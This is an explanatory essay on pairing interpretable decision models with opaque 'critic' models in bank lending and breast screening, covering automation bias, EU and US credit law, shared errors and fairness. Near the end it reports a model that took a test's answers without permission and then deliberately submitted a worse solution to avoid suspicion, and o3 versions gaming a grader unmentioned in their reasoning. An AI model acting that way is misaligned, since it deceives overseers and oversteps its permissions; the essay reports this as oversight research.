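Three other screening studies sent scans for an extra review when only the AI found them suspicious. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) analyses a trial of 54,991 women in which a consensus discussion settled these cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar design at one German screening unit. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues,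 2023) describes a Hungarian programme in which one additional radiologist made the decision.

| Study | Flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 |
| Ng and colleagues (live use) | 1,186 | 48 (4%) | 11 |

The German safety net found about nine cancers per 100 alerts, and the other systems found about one. This is partly because the German system raised alerts only for the most suspicious scans. It also alerted each radiologist separately, whereas the other systems flagged scans that both radiologists had already cleared, which left fewer cancers to find.

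A critic can be useful even if reviewers accept very few of its flags. In the first Hungarian pilot, one senior radiologist accepted only six of 396 flags, and all six women had cancer. In live use, a stricter setting would have cut the flags from 1,186 to 457 and still found ten of the 11 cancers. So most of the dismissed flags were probably false alarms, though the follow-up was too short to count the cancers that reviewers missed.

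The Swedish trial gives more reason to worry that people will dismiss the critic. When only one radiologist flagged a scan, the panel recalled 14.2 percent of the women, and 3.4 percent of those it recalled had cancer. When only the AI flagged a scan, the panel recalled 4.6 percent, of whom 22 percent had cancer. The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence from the software than from a colleague. But the AI's flags might have been a few obvious cancers and many obvious false alarms, in which case the panel was right to be selective. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the investigators planned to check later whether the dismissed flags included missed cancers.

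Accepting more flags also leads to more false alarms. At the German unit, adding the AI raised the number of cases for the consensus conference from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. The AI found ten more cancers, so 139 of the 149 additional recalls led to further tests for women who did not have cancer.

### When the advice is wrong

Laboratory studies can measure deference directly because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. According to a review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent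 among very experienced ones.

These readers saw the suggestion along with the scan and had just watched the system get ten cases right in a row. Both conditions encourage readers to defer to the system, so the study is closer to a worst case than to the German safety net, where radiologists had to commit to a reading before an alert appeared.

A missing warning can also mislead people. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 experiment in which ten readers examined the same scans with and without a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate was 71 percent without the tool and 39 percent with it. On normal scans that the AI wrongly marked, readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39 percent instead of 21 percent. In one example, the wrong marks had scores of 10 and 35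 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious.

False alarms did mislead people in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23 percent of scans unremarkable, down from 63 percent without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63 percent of scans either way. Experience protected readers completely in this study but only partly in the mammography study with wrong suggestions, so a bank can't assume that its senior officers won't be misled.

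Risk scores are harder to check than scans because there is no tumour to look for. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. The scores also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges or loan officers, but their task resembled a loan officer's. The results suggest that a reviewer who works from the same facts as the critic may add little, and that banks should compare acceptance rates across groups of applicants.

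An institution can also choose to let the critic's model decide. Vara, whose software raised the German alerts, now has European certification for a system that reports clearly normal scans without a radiologist reading them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara monitors each site and returns it to full human reading if performance signals move outside set limits. In the German data, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that automating those cases would have kept most of the gain in detection and cut recalls by 15 percent. Regulators and patients can see and dispute a choice like this. When reviewers drift into approving every flag, the model ends up deciding without anyone having chosen that, while the official procedure still names a person as responsible.

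### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Under European law, the score's influence matters more than the official procedure. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

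The leading case on credit scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually called SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked what information SCHUFA held on her, the agency told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

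The German court hearing the case saw that this would leave her without protection. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it had never seen how it was calculated. The Court of Justice agreed, and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding behind this, that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court then sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption applied, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

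Suppose the loan card gives a man 3 points and approves him, but the critic puts his risk of default at 16 percent and flags the approval. If officers turn almost all such flags into refusals, the flag has much the same role as SCHUFA's score, and the bank could hardly rely on the officer's signature to show that a person made the decision. The comparison is inexact because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations and the Court was concerned about a gap between them, whereas a bank that runs its own critic has all the information in one place. But a court could still ask whether an officer who nearly always follows the flag contributes anything, and the bank's log would provide the evidence.

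If the refusal counts as an automated decision, the bank has to fit it under one of the exceptions. Under the contract or consent exception, it must let the man have someone at the bank intervene, state his view and contest the result. He can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The card's own unreviewed refusals are automated decisions too, so a bank has these duties even without a critic. To meet its duty to explain a refusal, the bank can show the applicant the card's points, but for an opaque critic it would need the kind of approximate explanation that Rudin criticises.

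The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped this change. The member states settled their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and three-way negotiations are the next step (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a final law.

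### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law regulates the reason for refusing credit more than how the lender reached the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. Those reasons must be the real ones, and telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

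Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that combines a scoring system with human judgement must take its reasons for refusing an applicant from the stage the applicant failed. The man with 3 points passed the card, so the bank can't use the card's points to explain why it refused him. It has to give the facts the officer relied on.

If the officer looks at the file and finds that debt payments already take up 60 percent of the applicant's income, that is a specific reason the card leaves out. The critic led the officer to look, but the reason would justify a refusal even without the critic. If the officer finds nothing and refuses anyway, the real reason is the critic's estimate. The bank would then have to work out which facts drove an opaque model's output. If it picked a plausible fact from the file that had played no part in the decision, it would give a false reason.

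Most of the legal risk comes from flags against approvals. A flag against a refusal creates fewer difficulties. If the officer then approves the applicant, there is no refusal to explain, and if the officer upholds the refusal, the card's points are still the reason for it.

### Rules for reviewers

The German safety net sensibly has reviewers record their own view before they see the critic's. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this limits automation bias, though their study did not compare it with showing the alert first. A bank can't copy the rule directly. If officers receive only flagged files, they know the critic objected as soon as a file arrives, and they can infer the direction of the objection from the card's decision, which they can also see.

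The bank could fix this by mixing in some files that the critic didn't flag and hiding the card's decision until the officer has written down a view. Adding 200 unflagged files to 600 flagged ones makes reviewing take a third longer, but the bank gets an independent opinion on every flagged case, and the unflagged files also serve as the random check for errors the critic missed. Officers also wouldn't know which files the critic had passed, so they couldn't relax as the mammography readers did when the AI marked nothing.

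It is less clear whether the bank should show the officer the critic's score. An officer who sees a forecast of 4 percent beside the card's 14 percent may adopt the lower figure. But in an interview with RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. Without it, a reviewer can't distinguish a strong objection from a marginal one. Pointing to a place on the scan, as the German alert did, is better than either showing or hiding a score. Where the critic can't point to anything in the file, the bank could use the score only to decide which files to review first, without showing it to the officer.

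The most important rule is that every reversal must be justified by something in the file, since this preserves readable reasons and fits American law. But the rule is easy to satisfy insincerely, because almost any loan file contains something to worry about. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a rating after seeing AI output. In some cases the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, but in others they trusted it more than themselves. Under this rule, a loan officer who reversed a decision out of the same trust would have to write down some other reason.

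A bank can test whether the critic is in effect making the decisions by adding flags at random to old, closed files and asking officers to review them along with files the critic flagged. Suppose officers find grounds to reverse 55 percent of the decisions with real flags and 50 percent of those with random ones. With 300 files of each kind, a difference that small could easily be chance, and it would suggest that officers respond to the flag and find the reason afterwards. If they found grounds to reverse only 10 percent of the randomly flagged decisions, that would be good evidence that the contents of the file matter. The test needs no repayment outcomes and puts no applicant at risk.

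The last option is to allow flags in only one direction. The German alerts, for instance, appeared only when a radiologist had called a scan normal. A lender could let the critic question refusals but not approvals. In the swap-set example, this would cut reviews from 1,200 to 600. No applicant would lose a loan because of an opaque flag, and each reversal would produce a loan whose outcome the bank could observe.

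Officers who deferred to the critic would then lose the bank money instead of denying applicants loans. If the critic underestimated defaults, as TabPFN-3 did on all 14 loan datasets, officers who accepted every flag would approve too many risky borrowers. The bank would also keep lending to the 600 people whom only the card approves, 15 percent of whom default. But it has repayment records for people like them, so it can look for what the defaulters have in common and add a line to the card.

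## When are the critic's flags missing, wrong or arbitrary?

Even a loan officer with perfect judgement can't correct a wrong decision that the critic never flags. Some flags are wrong, and others appear only because the bank happened to choose one critic over another. Many of these faults come from the records both models learned from, so testing on more records of the same kind won't reveal them.

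### Errors that both models share

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a set of readable rules fitted to one of the datasets included the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

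Caruana also tells the story in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The researchers asked the doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that care.

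A neural network acting as a critic would not have flagged the error. Suppose 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die at home. The records reflect only the 5 percent death rate, so both models predict 5 percent and do not disagree. Held-out records appear to confirm the prediction because those patients also had intensive care. Caruana and colleagues take it as certain that the networks had learned the pattern. Logistic regression had learned it too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

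The doctors recognised the problem because they knew something not in the records. But people can read a model and still miss such patterns. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to 14,199 of the patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

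If the hospital corrects the readable model by raising its forecast for asthma patients to 20 percent but leaves the critic's at 5 percent, the critic may wrongly flag every decision to admit them. The correction would also fail the earlier test for revisions, because it makes predictions on held-out records worse. That test is unsuitable when past outcomes depended on treatment that the new decisions would change. The hospital needs medical evidence instead, and it has to correct the critic too.

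Caruana and colleagues mention several repairs for a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing the asthma column, though the latter might not be enough because the data also include wheezing. The project rejected the networks mainly because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For example, a network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women got more aggressive treatment.

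### Does a separate critic make separate mistakes?

A critic built by another team or with another algorithm may still make the same errors as the model it checks. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a similar assumption about software, that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had relied on this assumption when they proposed running several such programs and trusting the majority.

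Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that there would have been only about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently.

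Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four of them, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. These shared errors made the extra programs less useful, but a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

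Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that accounts for each model's confidence.

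*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports how strongly errors correlate between models judging which of two answers is better. A correlation of 0 means the models err independently, and 1 means they always err together. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between leading models and smaller ones that anyone can download was only 0.07.

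A bank can convert such a correlation into the number of errors its critic would miss. If two models have error rates *p* and *q* and an error correlation of ρ, then

share of cases both get wrong = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 cases, in which the deployed model is right on 90 percent and the critic on 92 percent. The 0.21 is the average Hossain and colleagues found among ten judges built from five small models.

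| Error correlation | Errors both models make | Share of the deployed model's 1,000 errors that the critic flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 92% |
| 0.07 | 137 | 86% |
| 0.21 | 251 | 75% |
| 0.56 | 536 | 46% |

These correlations come from language models, and two models trained on one bank's records could share more errors or fewer. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) offers closer evidence. It tested models on standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably made bad outcomes fall more often on the same people.

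The best way to choose a critic is to measure how much its errors overlap with those of the model it checks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the model it was checking than one from the same family. Second checkers helped most where their errors overlapped least, though the comparison covered only six set-ups.

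A single default doesn't show that a forecast was wrong, so a lender has to measure how much the two models' errors overlap across groups of borrowers, by checking whether both models miss a group's default rate in the same direction. To find errors like the asthma rule, people have to go through the scorecard line by line and ask whether anyone in the past treated applicants differently because of the fact on that line.

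### Outcomes the bank never sees

A lender never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, so it has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. This problem, known as selective labels, means the critic is least tested on refused applicants, who have the most to gain from a correct flag.

It can also produce wrong flags. Suppose 1,000 past applicants had files like that of the 45-year-old woman with 12 points. Officers phoned all of them and made exceptions for the 200 with the most convincing explanations. Eight of those borrowers, or 4 percent, defaulted. If the bank had also lent to the other 800, 132 of them would have defaulted, and the default rate for the whole group would have been 14 percent.

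The card forecasts 14 percent because the bank built it from older records, when it lent to nearly everyone. The critic was trained on recent loans, so its data include only the 200 exceptions. The data don't record the phone calls, so the critic forecasts 4 percent for anyone with such a file. A test on held-out loans would confirm this figure, because officers chose those borrowers in the same way. The critic would then flag the woman's refusal, even though nobody has yet heard her explanation.

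Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. One method gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones. Since the bank approved one in five of these applicants, each of the 200 it approved would count five times, and the estimate would still be 4 percent. This method works only if the officers' choices depended on nothing outside the file.

Another method assumes that refused applicants default at some multiple of the rate for approved borrowers with similar files. If the bank doubles the 4 percent rate for the 800 people it refused, the estimate for the whole group is 7.2 percent, which is below the 10 percent limit, so the flag remains. If it quadruples the rate, the estimate is 13.6 percent and the flag disappears. The bank can't tell from its records which multiple is right.

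*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) explains why collecting more records of the same kind would not help. When several models fit the data because some information is missing, choosing among them takes either a different kind of data, such as experimental results, or an extra assumption. The multiple is such an assumption. Records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders are a different kind of data and may help, but they cover only people whom another lender accepted.

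The most direct experiment is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the card refuses. The lending trial described earlier covered only people to whom the opaque model gave a low risk. A broader one would include some whom both models would refuse. In the swap-set example, the card refuses 3,000 people, and the challenger would approve 600 of them. The bank could draw lots and approve 20 percent of those 600 and 2 percent of the other 2,400:

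| Group | Refused by the card | Approved by lot | Expected defaults | Weight of each loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger would approve | 600 | 120 | 6 | 5 |
| Challenger would also refuse | 2,400 | 48 | about 10 | 50 |

The weights make the 168 loans represent all 3,000 refusals when the bank tests or retrains either model. The 48 loans in the second row give the bank its only direct evidence about refusals that both models get wrong, though a fifth of them will probably default. The bank would need to combine several years of such loans to learn much about any smaller group.

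Loans have to be assigned by the draw. If officers choose who gets one, the results again depend on things they learned by phone. Loans made after officers reverse a flagged refusal have the same problem, because a low default rate on them might be due to the officers' judgement rather than the accuracy of the critic's flags.

A default harms the borrower as well as the bank, so the bank might leave the riskiest applicants out of the draw, though it would then learn nothing about them. Hospitals have less freedom to experiment because, as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care to get better data. Doctors therefore depend more on reading the model.

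### Flags that depend on the choice of critic

Two critics can be equally accurate and still flag different people, which is an example of predictive multiplicity. Parikh describes two measures of it from Marx and colleagues (2020). Ambiguity is the share of people on whom at least two equally accurate models disagree. Discrepancy is the largest share of people on whom any one of these models differs from a chosen reference model.

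The earlier example of 100 borrowers shows the difference between ambiguity and discrepancy. At a tolerance of five points, it had three good rules. The first refused people with both a late payment and high card use, the second refused everyone with a late payment, and the third refused everyone with high card use. The rules disagree only about the 40 people with exactly one problem, so ambiguity is 40 percent. If the first rule is the reference, each of the other two differs from it on 20 people, so discrepancy is 20 percent.

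Parikh reports that Marx and colleagues found, on real data, that the choice of model changed the classification of more than 10 percent of people. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) add that the amount of multiplicity can change when the comparison includes several kinds of model instead of one. A bank that only retrains the same boosted critic with different random settings might therefore underestimate how many flags depend on its choice of method.

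In the example of 10,000 cases, suppose the hospital or bank has two critics, each 92 percent accurate. Each raises 600 flags, of which 400 are right. If the critics disagree with each other on 3 percent of cases, they share 450 flags, and each raises 150 that the other doesn't. A quarter of either critic's flags would therefore disappear if the institution switched to the other. In the table, half of those unshared flags are assumed to be right.

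| Rule | Flags | Flag precision | Flag recall | Errors left if the reviewer is right on 80% of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one critic | 600 | 67% | 40% | 720 |
| Flag only if both disagree with the deployed model | 450 | 72% | 33% | 765 |
| Flag if either disagrees with the deployed model | 750 | 63% | 48% | 675 |

Requiring both critics to flag a case makes the flags more reliable and less dependent on the choice of critic, but it leaves more errors uncorrected. If reviewers have time for 750 cases, they do better to review every case that either critic flags, and they can start with the cases that both flag.

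Adding more critics soon stops helping much. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. However many judges join, the figure can't exceed 1/ρ, which is just under five at that correlation and less than two at 0.56. (It measures how much averaging steadies the result and doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote.)

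A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 language models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. This favours having a person settle disagreements, provided the person can recognise the right answer and the disagreements are few enough to review.

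An arbitrary choice of critic most hurts applicants whose refusals the chosen critic doesn't flag but an equally good critic would. The bank can protect them by letting any refused applicant ask for the review that flagged cases get.

### Flags that fall unevenly on groups

A more accurate critic can also make decisions less equal. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. Alcarva identified a group of applicants likely to be disadvantaged from their postcodes and the origins of their surnames, which are only a rough substitute for knowing their ethnicity or income.

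The study measures inequality by the disparate-impact ratio, the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67. A neural network had a higher AUC of 0.792 but a lower ratio of 0.58.

Some of the figures are inconsistent, which makes the exact values less reliable. For logistic regression, the ratio and the reported gap of 5.7 percentage points imply approval rates of about 12 and 17 percent. Since about 85 percent of applicants repaid, a model that approved so few could not reach the reported accuracy of 78.5 percent. Alcarva also says the models did not use group membership, but lists a weight for it in the regression.

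Alcarva did not test the network as a critic, but the ratios suggest what could happen if a bank used it to check the regression. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and both models approve 600 people in the comparison group. The flag counts below are invented to fit the two ratios.

| | Comparison group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the regression | 600 | 402 |
| Approvals the critic flags | 60 | 90 |
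| Refusals the critic flags | 60 | 36 |
| Approved by the critic's own standard | 600 | 348 |
| Approved if officers accept half of all flags | 600 | 375 |

The critic flags more approvals and fewer refusals in the disadvantaged group. If officers accept half the flags in each group, the ratio falls from 0.67 to about 0.63, even though the deployed model hasn't changed.

Allowing flags only against refusals would prevent this fall. If half of those flags were accepted, approvals would rise to 630 and 420, and the ratio would stay at about 0.67. But 15 percent of refused applicants in the comparison group would get a second look, compared with 6 percent in the disadvantaged group.

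A critic can flag one group more often than another without being unfair, because the deployed model may make more mistakes in that group. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) notes that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, and that identifying discrimination requires a judgement about values and context. The bank should check flag precision in each group. If the bank's limit is a 10 percent default rate, and flagged approvals default at 14 percent in one group and 8 percent in the other, the flags are justified in the first group but too strict in the second. To check flagged refusals, the bank needs outcomes from randomised approvals.

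Alcarva also tested ways of reducing the disparity. Giving training records different weights raised the regression's ratio to 0.85 and lowered its AUC only to 0.723. Another method penalises a model during training if a second model can work out the applicant's group from its internal calculations. A boosted model trained this way had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, still three points above the original regression's AUC. Such a model might make a better critic than the unadjusted network, though a bank would have to check whether discrimination law lets it use group membership in training.

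If a bank adjusts only the deployed model, the critic could undo the adjustment. At a ratio of 0.85, the regression in the example would approve 510 people in the disadvantaged group. The critic, an unadjusted network, would approve 348, so it would flag at least 162 of the 510 approvals. If officers accepted most of those flags, much of the disparity would return.

### When applicants or conditions change

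Both models learn from past cases and can become unreliable when new cases differ. The pneumonia data illustrate how this might happen. About 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, meaning staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded values between 40 and 120, a range that includes nearly all healthy adults.

Suppose the hospital buys monitors that record everyone's heart rate. A healthy patient who would once have had a zero in the file now has a 75, and neither model was trained on such values. The readable model might treat 75 as harmless while the critic groups it with dangerously low rates and so flags many healthy patients. If both models happened to treat 75 the same way, the critic would raise no extra flags, even if both forecasts were wrong.

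A sudden increase in flags shows that something has changed, but not which model is right. The size of the increase also depends on which critic the institution chose. Parikh cites research by D'Amour and colleagues (2022) in which neural networks with similar accuracy in ordinary tests behaved very differently when the data changed. Reviewers should therefore first check a random sample of the new flags for a common cause, such as a new device or a new kind of applicant, before they change any individual decisions based on the flags.

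A bank can easily monitor the flag rate. If it gets 500 applications a week and usually flags 6 percent, it should expect about 30 flags, and chance would rarely produce more than 46. But if its software automatically widens the minimum gap between forecasts needed for a flag to keep the number of reviews constant, a rise in disagreements won't show up in the officers' workload. The bank should count disagreements at a fixed gap before it applies any limit on reviews.

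Some changes don't affect the flag rate. Suppose unemployment rises and borrowers with any given file become twice as likely to default. Their files look the same, so both models make the same forecasts and the critic raises no extra flags. Among 1,000 borrowers with 9 points or fewer, the card predicts 28 defaults, but 56 occur. If the bank waits for full two-year outcomes, it could keep lending on the old forecasts until then.

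Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier warning. The bank can compare their rate with the early rate among previous borrowers with similar scores. If the rate has doubled, the bank can raise both models' forecasts for new applicants or tighten its limit while it investigates. It can also retrain the critic on recent early payments, after which the critic may flag approvals that the card's old forecasts still allow. The bank should keep the previous version of the critic running for a while, so that it can tell which flags come from the new data and which changed only because it retrained the model.

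## Does the arrangement carry over to language models?

A loan officer can add up the five lines of a scorecard, but nobody can follow how the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in a language model, called weights, combine. The model uses them to write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies already let such models refund customers and change code. A bank would use an opaque critic to check an interpretable scorecard, so a company that wanted the same arrangement for these tasks would first need an interpretable language model for the critic to check.

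### Is there an interpretable language model to deploy?

Rudin doesn't think the arrangement carries over to language models. In the AIhub interview, she treats this as an unsolved problem because researchers haven't yet worked out what it would mean for a large language model to be interpretable. A scorecard is interpretable because a person can follow every step from the facts to the total. Nobody can follow every step of a calculation that uses billions of weights, so researchers have to choose which part of it people should be able to read.

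In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the calculation itself small enough to read. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

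In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the model copies the type from the opening mark. The model still did the tasks well when the researchers disabled everything except the circuits for those tasks, but did them badly when they disabled only the circuits.

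Researchers also predicted a mistake by reading a circuit, much as people can find faults by reading the loan card. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The average gets weaker as the text gets longer, so they expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Each circuit took about a day to interpret, even though the researchers had picked ones that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike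 the weights in ordinary models. There are still far too many for a reviewer to read.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Most of the network is opaque, but its last stage is readable. Before the model chooses a word, it has to express its internal state largely as a mixture of concepts. The score for each possible word is then the sum of contributions from at most 160 concepts, plus a remainder that nobody has interpreted. Up to 32 of these concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that the researchers fixed in advance, and the model learns the others itself. By the researchers' measure, the concepts account for about 89 percent of the output. They kept the remainder because removing it would have weakened the model too much.

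Steerling-8B adds up concepts much as a scorecard adds up points, but an opaque network computes how strongly each concept is present. A loan officer can check a scorecard's inputs, such as whether an applicant paid late. Steerling-8B can show which input words affected its output, which helps, but a reader still can't follow how it got from those words to the concepts.

The table compares Steerling-8B's average test scores with those of other open models of about the same size. The tests differ between the two versions.

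| Model | Base version | Version trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Making a model readable lowers its performance less than these gaps suggest, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. In controlled comparisons of smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept stage lowered performance slightly and that the loss did not grow with scale. But a company has to choose among existing models, and those in the table are far behind the best ones. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a concept stage may discard information that the task needs but the list of concepts doesn't cover. A critic could help with this missing information, as it could with the columns that the loan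 card omits.

No interpretable language model is available for demanding work. A language model can still check a scorecard's decisions, but a company that adds a critic to a language model is using one opaque model to check another.

### What carries over from scorecards

Rudin's case for simple models depends on noisy outcomes, but chance has little effect on whether a refund follows company policy or a program runs correctly. The success of scorecards is therefore no reason to expect a small, readable language model to match a large opaque one, though a readable one may still be possible.

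The same calculation applies to language models, with one change. When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which raises a flag. If models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, as in the tests by Kim and colleagues, the system would flag 240 of the 600 shared errors in the example of 10,000 cases. It would then flag 840 cases in total, and the deployed model would be wrong in 640 of them. Precision would rise from 67 to 76 percent, and recall from 40 to 64 percent. But in those 240 cases neither model has the right answer, so the reviewer has to find it without their help.

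The assurance that every decision has a reason people can read doesn't carry over to language models. The nearest substitute is the text a model writes about its own reasoning.

### Written reasoning as partial transparency

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal information that is missing from the answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes an example that Anthropic reported. A model got hold of a test's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the solution would probably have missed this.

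However, the same opaque network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and Madsen and colleagues point out that the written reason can be plausible without being tied to the computation behind the answer. Reading a model's reasoning alone therefore doesn't show whether removing a sentence would change its answer, whereas anyone can work out how removing a line from the loan card would change a decision.

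Højmark and colleagues measured part of this gap. They tested whether two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during training, tailored their work to the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. The two versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at pleasing it in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, a model acted to please the grader without writing about it. A reviewer can use written reasoning as a lead but shouldn't accept it as the reason for a decision.

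### Critics that write objections

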